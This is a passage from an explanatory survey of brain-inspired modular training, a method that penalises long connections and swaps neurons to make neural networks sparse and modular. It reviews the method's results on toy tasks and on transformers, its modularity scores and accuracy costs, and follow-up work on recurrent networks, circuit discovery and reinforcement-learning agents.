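The paper doesn't explain the three phases, but they are probably meant to let the network learn the task, then remove connections, and finally recover some accuracy. In the single-weight model, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 lets the aligned connection grow back from 0.75 to 0.975. The long connection would also return in that model, at 0.895. In a real network it may not, because shorter connections may have replaced it or the neuron at one end may have lost its other connections.

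The schedule varies between experiments. For a transformer and for images of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues raised λ in four stages of 10,000 steps (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3) and did not lower it afterwards.

### Images and transformers

The method needs only a distance between neurons, so the space need not be flat. For images, Liu and colleagues arranged each layer as a two-dimensional grid and stacked the grids in a third dimension. Otherwise, they only changed the distance formula and switched off swaps of the input pixels. The user chooses the space, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may require some prior knowledge of the task.

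Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow fewer swaps. BIMT penalises every matrix of trainable weights in a transformer, including those in the attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence. An attention layer consists of independent units called heads, so the algorithm can swap two neurons within a head, or two whole heads, but not neurons from different heads. The layers also read from and add to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer attached to the stream must use the same order of neurons, so a swap that shortens connections in one layer may lengthen them in others.

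Liu and colleagues also removed layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the activities in a layer, because it works against sparsity. Their two-layer transformer worked without it, and they left a more principled solution to future work.

### Taking the method apart

To find out what each ingredient contributes, Liu and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on a small regression problem. From four inputs, each network had to produce

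y₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and y₂ = x₁x₄ − x₂x₃.

The natural solution is to compute the products x₁x₄ and x₂x₃ separately, then add them for one output and subtract them for the other. The 2023 paper compares five ways of training: no penalty, L1 alone, L1 with the length-dependent cost ("local"), L1 with swaps, and all three together, which is BIMT.

The L1 penalty alone made the network fairly sparse but not modular. Adding either the length-dependent penalty or the swaps made it reasonably easy to read, although some long connections survived without the swaps. Full BIMT produced the simplest wiring, with two clearly parallel modules. Its test loss was higher than that of the network trained without any penalty; the preprint describes the increase as small and the published version as moderate. BIMT had a lower test loss than L1 alone on this task, but L1 alone was more accurate on two other formula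 tasks.

The condition with L1 and swaps is less informative than it looks. Its swaps must use lengths with A above zero, since at A = 0 no swap changes the cost. But a swap changes neither the network's function nor its plain L1 penalty. Apart from possible side effects on the optimiser, the result should therefore be the L1 network with its neurons rearranged to lower the length-dependent cost, and with the same modularity score Q, which doesn't depend on position. Swaps can affect what the network learns only when training also uses the length-dependent cost, because they then change which weights are penalised most.

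Part of the difference in wiring between L1 and the length-dependent penalty could come from the strength of the penalty. Two random points on a row are on average a third of its width apart, so with A = 2 and y* = 0.1, the average connection in a dense network has a length of about 0.77. Setting A to zero, which gives plain L1, reduces that length to 0.1. Unless λ rises to compensate, the L1 penalty therefore starts out nearly eight times weaker. Liu and colleagues don't report the values of λ, A and y* for this experiment, so readers can't check whether the two penalties were equally strong.

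Liu and colleagues also judged readability by eye, from drawings that show each weight as a line whose thickness is proportional to the weight's size relative to the largest in its layer. Small weights remain in the network, but their lines are too thin to see. In response to a reviewer, they added modularity scores averaged over five random seeds for eight other tasks. These scores compare only no penalty, L1 and full BIMT, so they don't measure how much of the gain in modularity comes from the length-dependent penalty and how much from the swaps. The project's code repository, KindXiaoming's *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*, lists a notebook for each of the later experiments but none for the five-way comparison.

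### Pruning

Liu and colleagues made one quantitative comparison of all five conditions, by pruning the networks trained on the two products. In each network, they set every weight and bias with an absolute value below a threshold to zero, then measured the test loss. Raising the threshold step by step gives a curve of test loss against the number of remaining parameters. The better curves stay low even when few parameters remain.

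L1 with the length-dependent penalty did as well as full BIMT, and both did better than L1 alone. The length-dependent penalty therefore seems to change the network itself, while the swaps mainly make its structure easier to see. Unequal lengths may produce the extra sparsity by discouraging duplication. If two neurons have the same activity, a plain L1 penalty is the same whether the next layer takes its input from one of them or half from each. With unequal lengths, the penalty is lowest when the next layer uses only the nearer one.

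In peer review, Liu and colleagues conceded that BIMT encourages sparsity and modularity at the same time, so they could not tell which of the two reduces accuracy. The pruning curves allow a comparison between networks with the same number of remaining parameters. On this one problem, the networks trained with the length-dependent penalty were more accurate than the L1 network at equal sparsity, so there is no sign that keeping connections short reduced accuracy beyond the effect of having fewer of them.

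## What brain-inspired modular training found on toy tasks

Liu and colleagues tried BIMT on eight small problems: three formulas, a two-dimensional classification task, two problems from group theory, a regression task for a small transformer, and handwritten digits. The structure of the formulas and the group problems is known in advance, so one can check whether the modules in the drawings match it. The preprint, last revised on 6 June 2023, compares BIMT only with training without a penalty. The journal version averages results over five random seeds, also compares BIMT with the plain L1 penalty, and reports modularity scores.

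### Three formulas

Liu and colleagues chose formulas with different kinds of structure. For each formula, they drew every input at random between −1 and 1 and trained a fully connected network to produce the outputs.

In the first example, y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³, so the two outputs share no inputs. The trained network split into two parallel modules, one for each output, and each module used only the inputs its output depends on.

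The second formula has three outputs, x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². The most efficient solution is to compute each square once and reuse it. One hidden layer of the trained network had exactly three active neurons, one for each square. Csordás and colleagues had found that ordinarily trained networks instead learned addition twice. The tasks differ, though, because here each square depends on a single fixed input, so the network doesn't need to route different inputs to a common part.

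The third formula is y = √I, where I = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)². The last active stage before the square root narrowed to a single neuron, whose activity correlated strongly with I. If everything passes through one neuron and the output is accurate, that neuron must encode I in some form. The correlation indicates that it holds roughly I itself and that the network takes the square root afterwards.

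With so few connections left, Liu and colleagues could also write down how the networks compute each piece. The first network squares a number x between −1 and 1 as

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), where σ(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)).

This works because σ(x) is close to x/2 + x²/4 near zero, and the term −1.33x roughly cancels the linear part. The approximation is rough at one end. It gives 0.98 at x = 1 but 0.83 at x = −1, where the correct value is 1 in both cases. The second network squares differently:

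x² ≈ 0.35σ[1.41σ(2.64x) + 1.99σ(−1.80x + 0.05)].

One inner neuron responds mainly to positive x and the other mainly to negative x, and the result is within 0.03 of the correct value at both ends. BIMT therefore shows where a network squares a number, but a literal translation of the weights would not contain the expression x² and would differ between the two networks.

Liu and colleagues propose BIMT as a supplement to symbolic regression, which tends to either find the exact formula or return nothing useful. A drawing that shows which inputs belong together could help even when the search fails. They tested this use only on formulas they already knew.

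### Two moons

The two-moon dataset contains points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, and the network must identify each point's crescent. After training with BIMT, only six hidden neurons were still useful, and the network classified every point correctly.

Liu and colleagues describe three stages of training. Up to about step 1,000, the network mainly learned to fit the data. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, it lost many connections but kept some to both outputs. After that, it dropped all connections to one output. This did not reduce accuracy because the prediction depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so one of them can stay constant.

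They then set the remaining weights to zero one at a time and redrew the class boundary each time. Every removal caused some misclassifications, so none of the weights was redundant. They could also write the whole classifier as one expression, in which the vertical coordinate enters through one neuron and the horizontal coordinate through three. The expression describes the classifier completely, but a network of six neurons is easy to inspect whether or not it is modular.

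### Addition modulo 59

In this task, the network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by 59. It treats each number as an arbitrary symbol with its own embedding, a list of 32 trainable values that start out random. The two embeddings pass through two hidden layers. Liu and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, and it reached 100% accuracy on the rest.

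When drawn, the trained network looks like a tree with three roots, which Liu and colleagues label A, B and C. Each root is a small group of embedding neurons. Plotting the 59 numbers by their values on each root's neurons gives circles for A and B and a three-dimensional bow tie for C.

Circles suit this task because adding angles wraps around, just as addition modulo 59 does. Other researchers had already found circles in such networks, but they first had to search for the right combinations of neurons. With BIMT the circles line up with individual neurons, probably because the L1 penalty also applies to the embeddings. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, a 2026 theory paper, reports that in networks with one hidden layer each neuron also settles on one circle, without the neurons being arranged in space. BIMT may therefore mostly reveal a division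 of labour that would exist anyway.

Liu and colleagues removed the modules one at a time to see how they work together. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without module A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C. They compare the way the modules work together to majority voting for error correction.

The accuracies don't fit a majority vote. If three voters each named one answer and the majority were always right, at most one voter would be wrong about any given pair of numbers. Removing that voter would leave two correct votes, while removing either of the others would leave a tie, which a coin toss would decide correctly half the time. Accuracy after a removal would be at least 50% for each voter and at least 67% on average over the three, but the actual average is 26%.

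A better explanation is that the modules add up scores. According to the account of earlier work in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on modular addition give each candidate answer c a score equal to the sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

over several values of k, where p is the modulus, here 59. Each k, called a frequency, corresponds to a different circle, on which the next number lies k steps further around. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle, and every other answer scores less.

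On one circle, the correct answer's lead over its closest rival is tiny. If the correct answer is 20 and k = 1, then 20 scores 1 while 19 and 21 score 0.994. But on a circle with k = 8, 19 and 21 score only 0.66. Adding the two scores increases the lead from 0.006 to 0.32, and adding a third circle with k = 20 increases it to 0.83. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same effect, in which low scores on some circles cancel misleading peaks on others.

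With exact arithmetic, one circle would be enough to give the right answer every time, because the right answer would always score slightly higher than the others. A small network computes the scores only approximately, so errors can overturn a small lead, and removing a circle then causes many mistakes. Removing a module might also disturb the neurons that receive its output. Comparing the results with the removal of random neurons would help separate the two effects, but Liu and colleagues don't describe such a control.

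Later experiments in Tegmark's group support the additive reading. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied modular addition in networks trained with weight decay instead of BIMT. Usually three to five circles survived training. When the researchers kept only one circle, the network could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. If each circle produced its own answer and the network took a vote, any one circle should have been fairly accurate alone.

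Liu and colleagues also argue for voting on the grounds that most of the networks they trained from other random seeds had an odd number of modules. An odd number of voters avoids some ties, whereas adding scores gives no reason to prefer odd numbers. But they show only a few networks, so this is weak evidence. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses "majority voting" more loosely, to describe many neurons, each biased by its own frequency and starting angle, whose contributions add up to a correct answer. The three modules cooperate in this sense, but none of them is redundant.

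### Permutations of four objects

The group S₄ consists of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the result of performing one after the other. After training with BIMT, it was correct every time and used only nine embedding neurons.

Liu and colleagues connect the number nine to representation theory, the study of representing group elements as matrices. If the four objects are at the corners of a tetrahedron, each rearrangement corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which a 3×3 matrix can describe. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had argued in 2023 that networks learn group operations through such matrices. A 3×3 matrix has nine entries, and Liu and colleagues write that the nine neurons agree exactly with this argument.

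A result in the paper's appendix contradicts the simplest version of this claim, that the nine neurons store the nine matrix entries or nine independent mixtures of them. If that were true, some linear transformation would turn the matrices into the learned embedding. Liu and colleagues searched for the best one from 100 random starting points, and every search left 56% of the embedding's sum of squares unexplained. They conclude that the relation is not linear.

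That means the learned embedding fits the 3×3 matrices barely better than random numbers would. Nine matrix entries can account for 9 of the 24 independent ways a quantity can vary over 24 group elements, so neurons with random values would leave about 15/24, or 0.625, unexplained.

One of the nine neurons is +1 for even rearrangements (those made with an even number of swaps) and −1 for odd ones. No weighted sum of the nine matrix entries has this property. That leaves eight neurons for nine entries, so the match between the two counts appears to be a coincidence.

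The embedding still has a clear structure. If we divide each neuron's values by its largest value, every neuron except the even-odd one is close to zero for some rearrangements and close to +1 or −1 for the rest. Liu and colleagues relate these patterns to subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a set of rearrangements that is closed under combination, such as the six that leave object 4 in last place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset, such as the six that put object 4 in first place.

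*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found similar neurons in networks trained without BIMT on rearrangements of five and six objects. Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup, and every network had at least two neurons that distinguished even rearrangements from odd ones. Many of the others in effect tested whether a given object ends up in a given place. With five objects there are 25 such tests, which together identify the result. Stander and colleagues used the same set-up as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm, which shows how hard it is to be sure of an interpretation even when the mathematics is well understood.

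The coset and matrix explanations can overlap. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) analyses functions that are constant on cosets and are also weighted sums of the entries of a matrix representation. Liu and colleagues suspect that their network combines several representations because the mixture is sparser than any one of them. By their measure, the learned embedding effectively uses about 80 of its 216 values, while three versions of the tetrahedron matrices use 108 to 153. Their explanation is plausible because BIMT penalises large embeddings. The readable drawing led them to the relevant neurons, but they did not identify which representations the network combines, so the algorithm remained partly unexplained.

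### A small transformer and handwritten digits

The transformer receives a number x₁, the product y₁ = wx₁ and a new number x, and must predict wx. The factor w changes from one sequence to the next, so the network has to infer it from the example. The exact answer is (y₁/x₁)x. The main text and the appendix differ on which quantities Liu and colleagues drew from the range between 1 and 3. According to the appendix, they were x₁ and x, which fits the stated aim of keeping x₁ away from zero, where the division fails.

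The transformer had two layers, one attention head per layer and embeddings of 32 numbers. BIMT made it very sparse, and the active neurons are easy to see in the drawing. Several of them correlated with w in a late layer, but none determined it alone. Pairs of neurons held more information about w, in a nonlinear form. When the inputs ranged from −1 to 1 instead, the predictions were poor for x₁ near zero, and the activity of one such pair changed abruptly between four regions. These findings show where the network holds information about w but not how it divides y₁ by x₁, so they fall well short of a readable program.

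Liu and colleagues trained a network with three layers of weights on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Training removed the connections from pixels at the edge of the image, which are always blank. Swapping neurons also moved the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the digits look alike. In the first layer, 38 neurons had large weights, and the patterns in those weights were more complex than edge detectors.

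Most of the weights appeared negative in the middle layer and positive in the last. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network works by "pattern mismatching", where the absence of certain patterns makes a digit more likely. But the appendix first describes the signs the same way, then reports that a count of the weights found more positive ones in the middle layer and more negative ones in the last. The interpretation depends on which description is correct.

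Unlike with the formulas, nobody could say what each part of this network does. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) later searched networks of this kind for a circuit that detects closed loops in digits.

### How modest the drop in performance is

Liu and colleagues report that BIMT reduces performance modestly or not at all. The table gives the figures from both versions. Losses are in units of 0.00001, and lower is better. Percentages are accuracies.

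| Task | No penalty, preprint | BIMT, preprint | No penalty, journal | L1, journal | BIMT, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent outputs | 580 | 740 | 520 | 790 | 740 |
| Formula with shared squares | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Formula with a square root | 12 | 130 | 12 | 18 | 130 |
| Transformer regression | 7.2 | 18 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 18 |
| Two moons | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
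| Addition modulo 59 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations (S₄) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | 98.5% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Three of the eight tasks are so easy that all methods reach 100%, so they can't show whether BIMT slightly hurts performance. On each of the other five, BIMT did worse on average than training without a penalty. In the preprint, BIMT's error rate on MNIST is 2.0%, a third higher than the 1.5% without a penalty. In the journal version, the difference is only 0.3 percentage points, about as large as the spread between seeds.

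The losses on two of the formulas rose much more. In the preprint, the loss with BIMT was about 8 times as high for the shared squares and 11 times as high for the square root. In the journal figures, the ratios are about 7 and 11. Plain L1 hardly raised the loss on the shared squares and raised it by half on the square root, so sparsity need not raise the loss this much, although the L1 penalty may have been weaker.

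The errors were still small in absolute terms. The loss is a mean squared error, so its square root gives the size of a typical error. For the square-root formula, the typical error rises from about 0.011 to 0.036, or about 3.5% of the average target value of 1.04. A network this accurate is good enough to reveal the structure of a formula, but its error would be too large for many scientific uses. The loss of accuracy could matter more on harder tasks, where networks are less accurate to begin with.

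The penalty stays on until the end of training and keeps shrinking useful weights. Deleting the weak connections and then training the remaining ones without a penalty might recover some of the loss, but Liu and colleagues don't report trying this.

### The modularity scores

All the modularity scores (Newman's Q) come from the journal version.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
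| Formula with independent outputs | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Formula with shared squares | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Formula with a square root | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Two moons | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 |
| Addition modulo 59 | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 |
| Permutations (S₄) | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
| Transformer regression | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 |
| MNIST | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

BIMT has the highest score on every task, but on the three formulas and modular addition, the L1 penalty alone accounts for 71% to 82% of the increase. Clune and colleagues had seen something similar in evolved networks, where penalizing the number of connections had much the same effect as penalizing their length. BIMT's advantage over L1 is much larger on the permutations and on MNIST.

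The scores for the transformer and MNIST remain below 0.3, the lower end of the range typical of networks with strong community structure. Liu and colleagues could also say least about separate parts on these two tasks. But a high score doesn't guarantee an explanation, since the permutation network has the highest score and its embedding is still only partly understood.

### Sensitivity to the starting weights

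Liu and colleagues tested how much the modules in the addition network depend on chance. They took one set of random starting weights, added noise to it and trained the network again. Even noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 considerably changed the wiring between the second hidden layer and the output, although the modules mostly stayed in the same places. They suspect that training passes through many branching points, where a tiny difference determines which solution the network reaches.

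Networks trained from different seeds varied even more in their details, but they shared the tree shape and a repeated pattern in which three neurons in one layer feed a single neuron in the next. The modularity score was also stable, at 0.535 with a spread of 0.027. The general kind of structure therefore seems to be reproducible, but a drawing of one trained network describes only that network. Someone who wants to explain a network in use would have to train that network itself with BIMT, since a modular copy trained separately might solve the task differently.

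In the journal version, Liu and colleagues name two main concerns about the method, this sensitivity and its scalability. They want a theory of when two networks count as equivalent, which would let researchers distinguish superficial differences in wiring from real ones. All the experiments ran on a laptop processor, usually within minutes and never for more than two hours. Drawings of every connection are useful only for small networks. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether BIMT remains effective on larger problems, and suggest that it may need an explicit hierarchy of modules within modules. They leave open whether fine-tuning a large language model with BIMT would make the model easier to interpret.

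## Tests and extensions of spatial training, 2023 to 2025

Liu and colleagues tested BIMT only on feedforward networks and one small transformer, and judged many of the results by looking at drawings. From October 2023, researchers applied BIMT and related methods to recurrent networks, to automated searches for circuits, and to agents that learn by trial and error. A plain L1 penalty had accounted for most of the rise in modularity on the formulas and on modular addition, so in each case it matters whether L1 alone would have done as well. Other researchers trained networks to form modules without giving the neurons positions.

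### A recurrent network on a grid

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained RNNs on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share component steps, so an efficient network would devote one group of neurons to each step and reuse it in several tasks. Earlier research had found such functional groups in RNNs, but the neurons in each group were not close together or strongly connected. Liu, Khona and colleagues wanted to know whether BIMT would bring each group's neurons together.

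Each network had 400 hidden neurons on a 20×20 grid, which gives 160,000 recurrent weights, and 20 of its 53 inputs indicated which task to perform. The penalty on a recurrent weight w between neurons a distance D apart was λ(1 + AD)|w|, with λ = 0.00001 and A = 1. Input weights, output weights and biases had a plain L1 penalty. If the grid has sides of length 1, adjacent neurons are 0.05 apart and opposite corners 1.9 apart, so a connection between corners has about 2.8 times the penalty of an equally strong one between neighbours. For the formulas in the original BIMT experiments, the corresponding ratio was 21. (The distance formula as printed gives values 20 times smaller, but the paper also reports connections at a distance of 0.6, so this is probably a misprint.)

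After training, only about 100 neurons were still important, and most of them lay in the middle of the grid. Connections weakened quickly with distance, but their strength peaked again at a distance of about 0.6, which probably reflects connections between modules.

The researchers then sorted the important neurons into functional clusters according to how much each neuron's activity varied in each task. They measured how compact these clusters were on the grid by the average size of a cluster and the share of isolated neurons, which have no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. The BIMT network scored significantly lower than its shuffled copies on both measures, while networks trained with L1 or without a penalty did not.

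The L1 network could hardly have done better, since its neurons stay in their random starting positions and shuffling only replaces one random arrangement with another. It may contain functional clusters that are just as distinct but scattered across the grid. A fairer test, which *Growing Brains* doesn't include, would first rearrange the L1 network's neurons to shorten its connections. The BIMT result is still informative because the penalty depends only on the weights, while the clusters are based only on activity. Neurons that ended up close together in the BIMT network also tended to do similar things.

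With the neurons on a grid, BIMT also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1, whether sparsity meant few active neurons or a short total length of wiring. The comparison by length favours BIMT because L1 doesn't discourage long connections. When the researchers arranged the neurons in a line instead, the two methods had similar trade-offs, as they did on a harder set of 84 tasks. The harder set is a better test of modularity, because a network can solve the 20 simpler tasks with hidden neurons that connect only to themselves. The clusters were again compact. BIMT therefore added spatial order with little or no loss of accuracy or sparsity, but it outperformed L1 in only one of the three set-ups. Liu, Khona and colleagues did not disable any clusters to find out what each one did.

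### Wiring costs in models of the brain

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues published a similar method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2023. They gave an RNN's neurons fixed positions in space and trained the network on a one-step inference task while penalising long connections. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes the system as a very simplified model of a brain under physical constraints. The networks became sparse, modular and "small-world" while still performing well, according to *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026). A small-world network has tight local clusters but only a few steps between any two neurons.

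These are also properties of brains, and the aim was to explain how brains acquire them. A network can have all of them without anyone being able to explain how it makes its inference. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the question of readability. Sheeran and colleagues measured the entropy of the trained weights, which is low when the weights follow a narrow range of patterns. Spatial networks had a specific, low-entropy kind of modularity that the baseline networks lacked, and the paper calls their connectivity "readily interpretable given the known spatial and communication constraints". Interpretable here means that the constraints explain why a connection exists, but not what it contributes to the computation.

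Later researchers replaced the artificial layout with measurements of real brains. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, spatial networks predicted brain scans that were not used in training, but only when the regions were in their true places. During training, the networks first followed the geometry, then partly departed from it as they learned the task. A wiring penalty and a task can therefore conflict, even when the layout comes from a brain that performs such tasks.

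Erb, Boccato and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions*, replaced trainable weights with trainable neuron positions. The size of each weight is the inverse of the distance between the two neurons, so neurons 4 units apart have a weight of size 0.25. Training moves the neurons and sets whether each one raises or lowers the activity of the neurons it feeds. With 2,048 hidden neurons, the network has more than 1.6 million connections but only 10,576 adjustable numbers.

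The spatial network reached 92.2% accuracy on handwritten digits. An ordinary network with 14 hidden neurons and slightly more parameters reached 94.3%, and one with 2,048 hidden neurons reached 97.5%. The spatial network tolerated pruning better, and was more accurate than both after 95% of the connections were removed. Erb and colleagues also suggest that plots of the neurons' positions help explain the network's decisions, but they support this only with example plots. Every distance between neurons is finite, so no weight is zero until someone prunes it. Without pruning, a reader who knows the positions must still account for every connection.

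### Automated circuit discovery

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that is enough to produce one behaviour. Conmy and colleagues automated part of the search for circuits in 2023, and in January 2024 Nainani tested whether BIMT makes such a search easier. Nainani trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits in the five ways that Liu and colleagues had compared on their regression problem, from no penalty to full BIMT.

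To find a circuit that detects closed loops, the search compares similar digits with and without them, such as an 8 and a 3. It runs the network on both images, then runs the 3 again with one hidden neuron's activity copied from the run on the 8, a technique called activation patching. If the outputs move close to those for the 8, the neuron probably matters for whatever distinguishes the two images. The search repeats this for every hidden neuron and keeps the k best in each layer as the circuit. Nainani used the same procedure to look for a circuit that detects straight lines, with pairs such as 4 and 9.

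In the table, the gap is the difference between the circuit's outputs and the whole network's outputs, so lower is better. Sparsity is the share of connections missing from the circuit.

| Training | Gap, loops | Gap, lines | Sparsity, loops | Search time, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |
| L1 and length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.2% | 94.3 s |
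| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 96.3% | 94.8 s |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |

Nainani concludes that BIMT significantly improves the quality of the circuits and the efficiency of the search, but L1 alone accounts for most of the improvement in the gap. For lines, BIMT and plain L1 are nearly tied. For loops, BIMT has a clear lead in this table, but the margins of error reflect only the choice of test images (50 samples of 500 each). Each method had only one trained network, so the figures don't show how much the gap would change with a different random start.

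Comparing L1 with and without swaps gives a rough idea of that variation. On their own, swaps only rearrange a network, so these two networks should differ by little more than chance. Yet their gaps differ by about 0.4 for loops and 0.3 for lines, in opposite directions. For loops, BIMT's lead over plain L1 is 1.07, which is larger than the 0.4 difference, but its lead over L1 with the length-dependent penalty is only 0.52.

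The gap also depends on the size of a network's outputs, which penalties can reduce by shrinking the weights. A gap of 1.27 in one network therefore isn't necessarily better than a gap of 2.34 in another. The difference in accuracy is small. On 3s and 8s, the loop circuit from the BIMT network was correct 97.0% of the time, and the one from the L1 network 96.1%.

The search did not become much faster either, taking 1.7% less time for loops and 2.3% less for lines than on the network without a penalty. Sparsity may have saved so little time because the search tries every neuron, however few connections it has. The circuits were sparser mostly because the networks they came from were sparser. Training with swaps also needed about 1.5 times as much memory and considerably more time.

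It's also unclear whether the circuits detect loops at all. An 8 differs from a 3 in the strokes on its left side, and a circuit that responded to those strokes would pass the same test. Checking the circuit on 0s and 9s, which have loops in other places, would have helped show whether it responds to loops or to those strokes. Nainani acknowledges the study covers one dataset and one type of network, and presents BIMT on transformers as future work.

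### Modules that steer an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and its policy network chooses an action based on each observation. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle extended BIMT to such networks in January 2025, in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. They used three small grid worlds. In the first, the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4×4 grid. In the second, it has to reach a goal on a 4×4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third is the obstacle task on a 3×3×2 grid, where the agent can also move forward and backward. The network received the positions of objects relative to the agent and had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

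Their penalty on a weight w across a distance d is

λ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1).

Neurons in adjacent layers are between 1 and about 1.41 apart. Subtracting 0.95 from each distance increases the contrast, because the factor multiplying |w| is then 0.05 for an aligned connection and 0.46 for the longest one, a ratio of about 9.

The logarithm favors concentrating strength in few connections. Under an L1 penalty, two weights of 1 are penalized as much as one weight of 2. Under the logarithmic penalty with λ = 1, the penalty for the single weight is 14% lower for connections of the maximum length (0.66 against 0.76), but only 2% lower for aligned connections, because the logarithm is almost linear for small values. The pressure to merge connections is therefore strongest for long ones. On these tasks, the logarithm gave better-separated modules than L1 at the same level of reward.

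Soligo and colleagues also added a step not in the original BIMT experiments. After training with the penalty, they deleted every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer and trained the rest without the penalty. This recovered some of the lost performance without making the modules less separate.

As λ increased, the networks split into one module for each axis of movement. The swaps moved the inputs that describe horizontal positions next to the actions "left" and "right", and did the same for the other axes. The modules eventually became fully independent in the obstacle tasks, but in the key task they still shared one input, the identity of the correct key, which every module needs.

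To find the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues ran the Louvain method on all neurons except the inputs, then assigned each input to the module it was most strongly connected to. Louvain tends to split modules at the boundaries between layers, so they merged adjacent pieces whenever this raised the sum of two scores. The first, isolation, is the share of a module's total connection weight that stays inside it. The second, agreement, compares the grouping with another based on which neurons are active together. It is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance. Merging raised isolation by 17% and agreement by 34%. Because the pieces were merged partly to increase agreement, a high agreement score is partly a product of the method and can't prove by itself that the modules have separate functions.

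They disabled a module by replacing all its parameters with −50, then watched the agent over 10,000 episodes. In one network for the three-dimensional task, this reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and in one for the key task, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95%. Part of this effect follows from the wiring alone, because a module contains the outputs for its own actions, and large negative weights leading into those outputs would probably make the actions rare whatever the module computed. A more informative result is that in the obstacle tasks, the remaining moves did not lead to failure any more often than before, so the other modules could still function.

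They also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module, which makes it act wrongly rather than not at all. In the network for the key task, up and down moves had led to success 37 times for every failure. The ratio of successes to failures fell to 9 to 1 when the vertical module was disabled and to 1 to 103 when its signs were reversed.

An appendix compares small policy networks that earned similar rewards, to separate the effect of distance from that of sparsity. With a weak penalty, distance weighting and swaps both made modules more isolated than sparsity alone did. With a strong penalty this advantage shrank, probably because very sparse networks have few connections left to cross between modules. Distance weighting also improved the agreement between wiring and activity, and its advantage over plain sparsity grew as the penalty got stronger. Swaps did not improve this agreement.

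At the value of λ where the modules first appeared, the average reward was 11.4% lower in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% lower in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% lower in the key task. Training took 17% longer. The final networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty.

Soligo and colleagues used spatial training to expose a flaw in an agent that plays the video game Pong. The agent moves along only one axis, and its network formed a single sparse module. A drawing of the network showed a strong connection from the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always follows the ball, so its position is a shortcut that would fail against an opponent who plays differently. After they removed that input and retrained the agent, it performed only slightly worse. Other researchers had already found this flaw in Pong agents using different methods. Because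 the network had only one module, a plain sparsity penalty might have exposed the flaw just as well.

### Training for modules without positions

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) obtained modules by adding noise to the neurons. Real neurons fire less regularly when they are more active, so they set the variance of the noise to σ²|h|^α, where h is the neuron's activity. With α = 0, the variance is the same for every neuron. With α = 1, the noise resembles that of real neurons (Poisson noise), and with α = 2, its standard deviation is proportional to the activity.

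The test network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and had to apply four unrelated functions to four inputs, one function per input. It formed four separate channels when α was 1 or 2 but mixed the inputs when α was 0.

Noise can favour separation, as in a linear network that copies two inputs to two outputs through two hidden neurons. In the separate version, each hidden neuron carries one input. In the mixed version, one carries the sum of the inputs and the other their difference, each divided by √2, and the outgoing weights undo the mixing. If a noisy neuron feeds another neuron through a weight w, the noise adds σ²w²|h|^α to the receiving neuron's expected squared error. The table gives the total error from noise over the examples (1, 0) and (0, 1), in units of σ².

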